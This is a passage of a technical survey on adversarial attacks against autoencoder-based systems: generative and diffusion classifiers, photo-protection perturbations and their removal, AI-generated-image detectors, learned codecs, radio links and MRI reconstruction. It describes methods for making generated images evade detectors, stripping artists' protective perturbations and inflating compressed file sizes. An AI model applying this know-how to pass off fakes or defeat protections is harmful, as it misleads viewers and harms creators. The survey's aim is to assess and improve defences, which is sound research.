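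A simple version of this approach has a provable margin. Suppose the classifier has one decoder per digit, searches each decoder for the closest image it can produce, and chooses the digit with the smallest distance. An image of a 3 might be at distance 2 from the 3 decoder's closest image and 6.3 from the 8 decoder's. A perturbation $\delta$ can change each distance by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, so the 8 cannot become closer than the 3 unless $2\|\delta\|_2$ exceeds 4.3. The margin is about 2.15, or roughly 20 brightness levels out of 255 if the attacker spreads the change evenly over an MNIST digit. The guarantee holds only if the search finds the closest image. If an encoder estimates the code in a single pass instead, the attacker can fool the encoder.

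In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built a classifier on this principle, which they call analysis by synthesis. It learns a separate distribution of images for each digit. They derived bounds on its robustness and attacked it with many existing methods and a new one designed around its structure. They reported state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST for perturbations measured in L2, in L-infinity and by the number of changed pixels. Most successful perturbations pushed the image strongly towards the point where a person would also hesitate between the original digit and the classifier's wrong answer.

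*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) made a similar claim about classifiers based on deep generative models. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined it along with twelve other published defences and circumvented all thirteen, reducing accuracy substantially below the original claims. Nearly all of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the generative classifiers targeted the most important parts of the defence and used a more suitable objective. Schott and colleagues' model was not among the thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues also caution that a broken evaluation does not prove the underlying idea worthless.

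Generative classifiers also struggled with more complex images. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier VAE-based versions classified fewer than half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The paper's hybrid feeds both the image and the features of an ordinary pretrained network into a VAE-based classifier. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10, without training on attacked images, is above 80 per cent at an attack budget of 0.05 and 50 per cent at 0.1.

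The evidence for this robustness is thin. Zhao and colleagues used two standard gradient attacks. The stronger one, projected gradient descent (PGD), took 30 gradient steps while keeping the change within the budget. They describe no attack designed around the VAE, which draws random codes whenever it makes a prediction. They also say that PGD used the L2 norm. If so, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than half a brightness level.

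### Diffusion classifiers and adaptive attacks

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and one can train it to do so for a stated class. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turn such a model into a classifier. They add noise $\epsilon$ to the image at several strengths $t$ to obtain $x_t$, let the model predict the noise under each class $y$, and compare the errors:

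$$p(y|x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\big]\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y')-\epsilon\|_2^2\big]\big)}.$$

The weights $w_t$ set how much each noise strength counts. The classifier picks the class with the smallest weighted error, much as the example with one decoder per digit picks the closest reconstruction. Chen and colleagues show that an ideal diffusion model would favour the class whose real examples lie nearest to the image. Trained models fall short of this, so the classifier first adjusts the input to make it more probable under the model. This step resembles the HMC defence for VAEs, except that it changes the image instead of the code.

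Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 75.67 per cent on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, 4.77 percentage points above the best model trained on attacked images. They computed gradients through the whole defence and passed them to AutoAttack. The gradients varied little from run to run, which they take as a sign that the defence did not just seem strong because of its randomness.

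They also attacked DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Using exact gradients and a suitable step size, they reduced its accuracy from 71.29 to 44.53 per cent. The attacks could not make the diffusion model output an image of a different class, but enough of the perturbation survived the cleaning to make the classifier mislabel the image. Many of Kos and colleagues' classifier attacks likewise changed the label while the picture stayed right.

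Later work gives reasons to distrust high scores for defences of this type. Attacks on random defences usually average the gradient over many runs. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on cleaning images with diffusion models, cites evidence that AutoAttack is weaker than PGD against random cleaning steps when both use averaged gradients. Chen and colleagues relied on AutoAttack, although the low variance of their gradients makes the problem less likely. The concern applies more strongly to *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024), which reports 79.52 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack for a classifier built from Stable Diffusion without further training.

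*Beyond Classification* (2025) tested diffusion cleaning against attackers who include the diffusion step in their optimisation. With little added noise, the defence preserved performance on clean images but became much less effective against these attackers. With a lot of noise, it resisted every attack in the study. Adding more noise destroys more of the perturbation but also more of the image's detail, as coarser rounding does in a low-bitrate codec.

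Diffusion models can also supply features for an ordinary classifier. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on such features and reports good robustness without training on attacked images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) judges a method of this kind less robust than training on attacked images and says it relies heavily on randomness at test time. The paper also notes that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes more resources.

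Chen and colleagues' classifier uses both. None of these later studies reports an attack on it, so the 75.67 per cent figure still depends on its designers' own tests.

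## Autoencoders inside image generators, detectors, codecs and scanners

A diffusion model that works on pixels has to process the full image at each of its many denoising steps. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, avoid most of this work by denoising compressed latent codes instead. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses a 512 by 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. A denoiser, often a U-Net, learns to remove noise from such codes, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished code into an image.

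The autoencoder's training loss combines the pixel-level, perceptual and adversarial losses described earlier with a KL term. None of these terms limits how strongly the encoder amplifies a small input change.

Generating an image from text alone does not involve the encoder. The encoder matters when a user supplies a picture to edit or to train on. A common way to edit a photograph is to encode it as $z_0$, add noise $\epsilon$ to get

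$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and denoise the result under the guidance of a text prompt. The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ rises, so a larger $t$ preserves less of the original. A perturbation of the photograph can reach the denoiser only through $z_0$.

### Perturbations that protect photographs

People who post photographs may want to stop others from editing them with such a model. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) proposes a method, known as PhotoGuard, in which the owner adds an imperceptible perturbation before posting. The simpler version pushes the photograph's code towards a target code $z_{\mathrm{targ}}$, such as that of a plain grey image:

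$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le c}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\mathrm{targ}}\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder. This is a latent attack carried out by the photograph's owner. The editing model then starts from a code that has little to do with the picture. A stronger version optimises the perturbation through the diffusion process as well. According to Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, it takes a lot of computation and requires knowing the editing procedure in advance.

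AdvDM, another early protection, maximises the denoiser's own training loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \epsilon\|_2^2,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise that the denoiser predicts. This objective appears to target the denoiser, but Xue and colleagues argue that most of the damage comes from the encoder.

### The encoder and the denoiser compared

Xue and colleagues found that AdvDM, PhotoGuard and a related method, Mist, could change the latent code ten times as much as the pixels, measured on a normalised scale. When they encoded and decoded the protected images without running the denoiser, the results showed much the same blur, distortion or target pattern as the edited images. They also left the denoiser's derivative out of AdvDM's gradient, which doubled the speed and halved the memory use without weakening the protection.

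In a further experiment, they attacked the code directly, allowing changes nearly ten times as large as the pixel budget, and the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. Some codes within that larger budget may still be harmful, because it probably includes many of the codes that the pixel attacks reached. If a code already depicts a damaged picture, the edit will be damaged even if the denoiser works correctly.

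*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a small experiment on fine-tuning, where a user trains the model on a few pictures of one subject. Attacks on the codes had much less effect than attacks that could use the encoder's gradient. Inside a pixel-based denoiser, the perturbation had little effect in the downsampling and middle layers. The effect became substantial partway through the upsampling layers, then shrank towards the output. Yang and colleagues suggest that connections carrying early features directly to late layers weaken the perturbation.

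*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) seems to contradict this. It perturbed input images to change the output of one chosen component as much as possible. The attack used 15 optimisation steps and changed each pixel by at most 0.1. The table gives the MS-SSIM between edits of the original and perturbed images, so lower values mean more damage. Instruct-pix2pix is an editing model that follows written instructions.

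| Component whose output the attack changes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Instruct-pix2pix |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.485 | 0.338 |
| U-Net denoiser | 0.270 | 0.399 |
| Decoding stage | 0.402 | 0.364 |
| None (Gaussian noise) | 0.510 | 0.457 |

On Stable Diffusion, attacking the denoiser's features did by far the most damage, while attacking the encoder did little more damage than noise. On Instruct-pix2pix, attacking the encoder did the most damage by this measure, but attacking the denoiser produced the edits that matched their prompts least well.

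However, every perturbation in this experiment entered through the pixels and passed through the encoder. The comparison therefore shows which objective guides the attack best, but not which component amplifies the perturbation. The encoder could do most of the amplifying even when the denoiser's features are the better guide to a harmful direction. The encoder attack's poor result on Stable Diffusion also suggests that it was poorly optimised, since PhotoGuard's encoder attack disrupts edits much more strongly in other studies.

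### Diffusion without an encoder

Pixel-space diffusion models have no encoder to attack. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked both pixel-space and latent diffusion models by maximising the denoiser's loss. The table shows the FID of the edited images. An FID above the clean score means the attack damaged them.

| Model | Type | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
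| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT-256 | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixel | 186 | 187 | 188 | 187 |

The attacks badly damaged the latent models but barely affected the pixel models. Xue and Chen attribute the difference to the encoder and conclude that diffusion itself is robust. But the models also differ in architecture, training data and resolution, and the attacks come from work on latent models.

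Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, later designed an attack for pixel-space models. It disturbs the denoiser's internal features and uses a separate VAE to keep the altered image looking natural. The attack damaged edits made with leading pixel-space models, and they conclude that such models resist pixel-level perturbations but not perceptual ones. So although the encoder is the easiest route into a latent diffusion model, removing it does not protect against every attack.

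### Removing and renewing the protection

Protection that depends on one encoder's errors fails if an editor first cleans the image or uses a different encoder. Xue and Chen added a little noise to protected images and removed it with a pixel-space diffusion model. Edits of unprotected images had an FID of 166. AdvDM's protection raised it to 297, and this cleaning lowered it to 161. Cleaning with a latent diffusion model left it at 300, probably because that model's encoder was also vulnerable to the perturbation.

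*CAT* (2025) changed the encoder instead. It confirmed that protected images have distorted codes, with larger shifts than random noise with the same size limit causes. Fine-tuning the encoder with a small added module reduced the distortion. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) also fine-tunes an encoder to map protected images to corrected codes, and leaves the decoder unchanged. In both cases, the editing model then starts from a more accurate code.

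In response, Yang and colleagues designed AntiPure, a protective perturbation that attacks the cleaning model itself. Cleaning preserves an image's large structures, so AntiPure mostly disturbs fine texture and cannot cause the structural damage that an ordinary encoder attack does. *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) reports disrupting edits with little knowledge of the target model.

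*VOID* (2026) tries to make the encoder's standard deviation $\sigma$ as large as possible, so that the sampled code is mostly noise. An editing system that used the mean $\mu$ without sampling would avoid this part of the damage. *VETO* (2026) tested protections on FLUX.2, a more recent editing model. Perturbations computed on one version still worked on versions with different numerical precision or added style training, and on a smaller model from the same family. However, an image's owner cannot know which model or cleaning step someone will use later.

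### Smooth robust latent encoding

SRL-VAE, the method with which Lee and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder, addresses the weakness directly. For each training image, it searches for the perturbation within 8/255 that makes the reconstruction worst, using ten gradient steps. It then updates the encoder's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\|\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}_\theta(x+\delta)) - x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS} + \alpha\big(\|\mu-\mu_0\|_2^2 + \|\log\sigma^2-\log\sigma_0^2\|_2^2\big).$$

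The last term keeps the encoder's output for the clean image close to the original encoder's output, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$. The decoder $\mathcal{D}$ stays fixed, so existing denoisers can use the new codes. Training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 images.

Lee and colleagues then edited 100 photographs protected by PhotoGuard, Mist or Glaze, a tool for protecting artists' styles. The table gives the FID between edits of the protected and unprotected versions. FID is a rough measure with so few images, but the differences are large.

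| Protection | Original encoder | SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

The retrained encoder also resisted Nightshade, which poisons a model's training data so that, for example, a request for a cake produces a car. It held up against poisoned images with perturbations of up to 15/255, well above the limit used in its training. The same smoothing thus helps developers protect their models from poisoning, but also makes artists' protections easier to bypass.

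Image quality mostly improved. On clean COCO photographs, reconstruction FID fell from 8.79 to 7.92, although LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. The pattern was the same on ImageNet photographs. A diffusion model trained briefly on the new codes generated images of almost the same quality, with an FID of 91.27 compared with 91.54.

The term weighted by $\alpha$ limits how far the encoder can change. Without it, PSNR on COCO rose to 26.55 dB, but LPIPS worsened to 0.23 and FID to 15.46, so the reconstructions were more accurate pixel by pixel but less realistic. On images protected by PhotoGuard, PSNR was 21.79 dB with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 28.38 dB with $\alpha = 0.001$. Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.01$ as a compromise.

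The editing comparison appears to use the same protected images for both encoders. If so, the perturbations target the original encoder, and an image owner who optimised them against SRL-VAE might cause more damage. The large drop in damage therefore does not show how well SRL-VAE would resist an adaptive attack.

### The decoder's part in generation

The decoder can also produce visible errors without an attacker. A denoiser never produces exactly the codes that the encoder would, so every generated code contains a small error. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) found that noise of only 0.1 in high-dimensional codes produced visible artefacts. It attributes this to the many directions in such codes where no training image lies, because a decoder that responds to those directions can accumulate many small errors. The total noise also grows with the size of the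 code. Noise of 0.1 per coordinate has a typical length of 0.4 in a code of 16 numbers and 3.2 in one of 1,024.

The paper fine-tunes the decoder to tolerate such noise. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) reports that autoencoders with random codes withstand latent noise better than deterministic ones. Lu and Chen found no such advantage when they attacked the code, so tolerance of random noise poorly predicts tolerance of deliberately chosen changes.

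*RoAR-VAE* (2026) trains an autoencoder to reconstruct clean images and predict a pretrained vision network's features from corrupted codes. An image generator trained for 32,000 steps on codes from a version with the feature prediction alone scored 60.89 on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, compared with 47.60 for the same generator with an ordinary VAE. These results concern random corruption in the code and provide little evidence about perturbations of the input.

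### Why a small error can reveal a generated image

Some detectors of AI-generated images run an image through an autoencoder and measure the reconstruction error. An image from a latent diffusion model came out of that model's decoder in the first place, so the same autoencoder can usually reproduce it closely. A camera photograph contains details that no code represents exactly, and its reconstruction loses more. AEROBLADE, a detector of this type, computes

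$$\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,\ \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\big)$$

and labels the image as generated if the result is below a threshold. It needs no training. Someone who wants to pass off a generated image as real has to raise this error without visibly changing the image.

A small calculation shows how this can work even when the autoencoder is stable. Let $r(x) = x - f(x)$ be the difference between an image and its reconstruction, and let $J$ be the autoencoder's Jacobian. Then

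$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + (I-J)\,\delta.$$

The reconstruction error stays the same if the autoencoder copies the perturbation exactly, but it can rise if the autoencoder amplifies or drops the perturbation. Suppose a generated image has a typical error of 3 brightness levels, and the attacker adds an unrelated pattern of 4 levels that the autoencoder drops. The error rises to 5, although the reconstruction has not changed. The harm here comes from the decision rule, which treats the distance between an image and its reconstruction as evidence of where the image came from.

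### Attacks on training-free detectors

In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked AEROBLADE and two refinements of it, HFI and RDD. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy, because plain backgrounds are easy to reconstruct whether or not an image is real. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated images harder to reconstruct. They tested the attacks on 100 real photographs and 300 images generated by Midjourney 5, Flux.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

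One attack moved the latent code as far as possible from the original, and the other maximised the LPIPS distance between the image and its reconstruction. Both used 20 gradient steps and perturbed only the generated images. Demchenko and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random real image has a higher error than a random generated one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

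The scores generally fell to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255. A score below 0.5 means the detector rates the generated images as more real than the photographs. The attack on LPIPS was more effective, but it also changed the image more. In one comparison at 3/255, the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images was 0.38 for this attack and 0.24 for the latent attack.

An attack that maximised squared error was much weaker, probably because the detectors measure LPIPS. It still worked against AEROBLADE and most configurations of HFI and RDD. The choice of distance therefore affects how easily an attacker can raise the error, but using a perceptual distance does not by itself protect a detector.

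Demchenko and colleagues computed the perturbations without using any particular detector, and the same images fooled all three. Attacks on one autoencoder also reduced the scores of detectors that used another. This helps an attacker because detectors often combine several autoencoders and take the smallest error, so the attack has to raise the error of every one. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression also made unattacked images harder to classify.

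RDD's full version adds a second score, based on how well a diffusion model can reverse noise in the latent code. This score became more accurate as the perturbations grew, because the perturbations moved the codes away from those the diffusion model had learned. In a test on 100 Midjourney images, it recovered much of the loss under the latent attack and less under the LPIPS attack. An attacker who optimised against both scores might remove that advantage.

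### Attacks on trained detectors

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied AEROBLADE and two detectors that feed reconstruction errors to a trained classifier, DIRE and LaRE². DIRE inverts a diffusion process and runs it forward again, then measures the error in pixels. LaRE² adds noise to the latent code and measures how well a denoiser predicts that noise. They tested the detectors on images from ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each generator.

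An attacker with full knowledge of the detector and a maximum perturbation of 8/255 reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every case with 100 gradient steps. The attack could raise or lower the reconstruction error, making real photographs appear generated and generated images appear real. Random noise of the same maximum size did much less damage in some cases. On FLUX images, DIRE still reached about 85 per cent accuracy and LaRE² about 75 per cent, so the attack depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size.

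When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator used to train the detector, average accuracy fell to between 49 and 52 per cent, which is what a detector would score by giving every image the same label. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors often give unfamiliar inputs a single label. AEROBLADE always labelled pure noise "real", while DIRE trained on ADM images always labelled it "generated". A transferred attack can therefore make a detector useless without producing the label the attacker wants.

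Cleaning attacked images with a diffusion model left the detectors' accuracy near 50 per cent in most cases. It also reduced accuracy on unattacked images, to 62.8 per cent for DIRE, 51.1 per cent for LaRE² and 53.8 per cent for AEROBLADE. The diffusion model's output replaces the faint details that the detectors measure.

Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked examples, gave mixed results. Each cell in the table shows accuracy before and after an attack.

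| Generator | DIRE | LaRE² |
|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4%, 0.0% | 74.0%, 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6%, 0.0% | 98.1%, 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4%, 0.0% | 76.0%, 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4%, 3.4% | 75.5%, 38.5% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the signal an attack replaces. For DIRE, the attack changed the error features by about 90 per cent of their original size, leaving little information for a classifier to use. LaRE²'s features changed less, especially on FLUX images.

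However, the training used approximations that may have contributed to the failures. Computing gradients through a diffusion process for every training example takes a lot of computation. For DIRE, Jiang and colleagues therefore perturbed the error features directly, by at most 0.0089, so the classifier was never trained on features from attacked images. For LaRE², they altered the images but ignored the gradient through the error calculation. They do not say whether the final test included that gradient. If it did not, a stronger attack could lower the 90.3 per cent achieved on FLUX.

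### Picture quality and file size in learned codecs

In a learned codec, an attacker can target either picture quality or file size. The quality attacks described earlier had average gains of about 3 to 11 across the encoder, rounding step and decoder combined. Rounding can suppress or amplify a perturbation. A code value that moves from 2.10 to 2.12 still rounds to 2, so the change disappears, but if it moves from 2.49 to 2.51, the rounded value jumps from 2 to 3, which is 50 times the original change. Existing measurements of whole codecs don't show how much each part contributes to the gain.

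File size depends on how probable the code is under the codec's model of typical codes, since a value with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. If a coordinate has a standard normal distribution under that model and the codec rounds it to a whole number, the value 0 takes about 1.4 bits and the value 6 takes about 26. A perturbation that causes the encoder to produce improbable values for many coordinates can therefore make the file much larger, even if the decoder reproduces the picture well.

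In *Denial-of-Service Attack on Learned Image Compression*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used almost invisible perturbations to increase the number of bits in the compressed image. The increase was by a factor of up to about 56 with full access to the codec, and up to about twofold without it. An attacker could use this to fill storage or overload a connection with images that look ordinary.

### Radio links with learned encoders and decoders

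Some experimental radio systems use an autoencoder to send messages. The transmitter's encoder turns one of $M$ possible messages into a short signal $x$, and the receiver's decoder identifies the message from what arrives. In Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, the attacker broadcasts a perturbation $p$, and the receiver gets

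$$y = x + n + p,$$

where $n$ is ordinary noise. The encoder has already finished its work, so the failure occurs in the decoder. This resembles Lu and Chen's attacks on latent codes, with the power of the attacker's transmitter as the budget.

Unlike an image codec, this kind of autoencoder adds redundancy so that the message survives noise. It also outputs one of a fixed set of messages, so a perturbation succeeds, as it would against a classifier, once it pushes the received signal across a decision boundary. Ho and colleagues search for damaging signals with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates. This method can work where channel noise makes gradients unreliable. When the receiver is unknown, they optimise against several substitute models and combine the results. They report that the attacks substantially reduced reliability in simulations, but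 these simulations don't show how well the attacks would work over real radio equipment.

### Medical scanners

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), software computes an image from the scanner's measurements. The scanner can take fewer measurements than the image has pixels, which shortens the scan. The software has to recover the image $x$ from the measurements $y = Ax + e$, where the matrix $A$ describes the scanner and $e$ is noise. When a neural network does this reconstruction, the scanner acts as a fixed encoder and the network as a decoder.

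Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six such networks in *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI*. Tiny perturbations to the image or the measurements could produce severe artefacts. Some networks also failed to show small added details, and some performed worse when given more measurements. Classical methods, which look for an image with a simple structure that fits the measurements, handled the same perturbations well. But Antun and colleagues had optimised those perturbations against the networks, so the comparison favoured the classical methods.

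Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) made a fairer comparison in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Neural Networks*. They computed separate worst-case perturbations for the networks and for total-variation minimisation, a classical method that favours images with few sharp changes. Standard networks were resilient to both random noise and these perturbations, and adding noise to the measurements during training helped.

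In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) found that trained networks, untrained networks and classical methods were all vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen perturbations. Neither study supports the claim that learned methods are always less stable, though their findings differ on how stable these methods are in absolute terms.

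A simple bound explains why changing the method cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by a small lesion, and a method reconstructs each of them to within a distance $d$. The two reconstructions are then at least $\|x_1-x_2\|_2 - 2d$ apart, so the method's gain from measurements to image must be at least

$$\frac{\|x_1-x_2\|_2 - 2d}{\|A(x_1-x_2)\|_2}.$$

If the lesion changes the image by 5 and the measurements by only 0.1, a method with $d = 1$ must have a gain of at least 30. A method with a lower gain would have to reconstruct at least one of the two images less accurately, perhaps by missing the lesion. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) develop results of this kind in *The Troublesome Kernel*.

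The bound applies to both classical and learned methods because it depends on what the scanner does not measure. A network can still be less stable than the bound requires, and the extra fragility then comes from the learned decoder. Darestani and colleagues found that methods with better overall reconstruction quality also recovered fine details more accurately.
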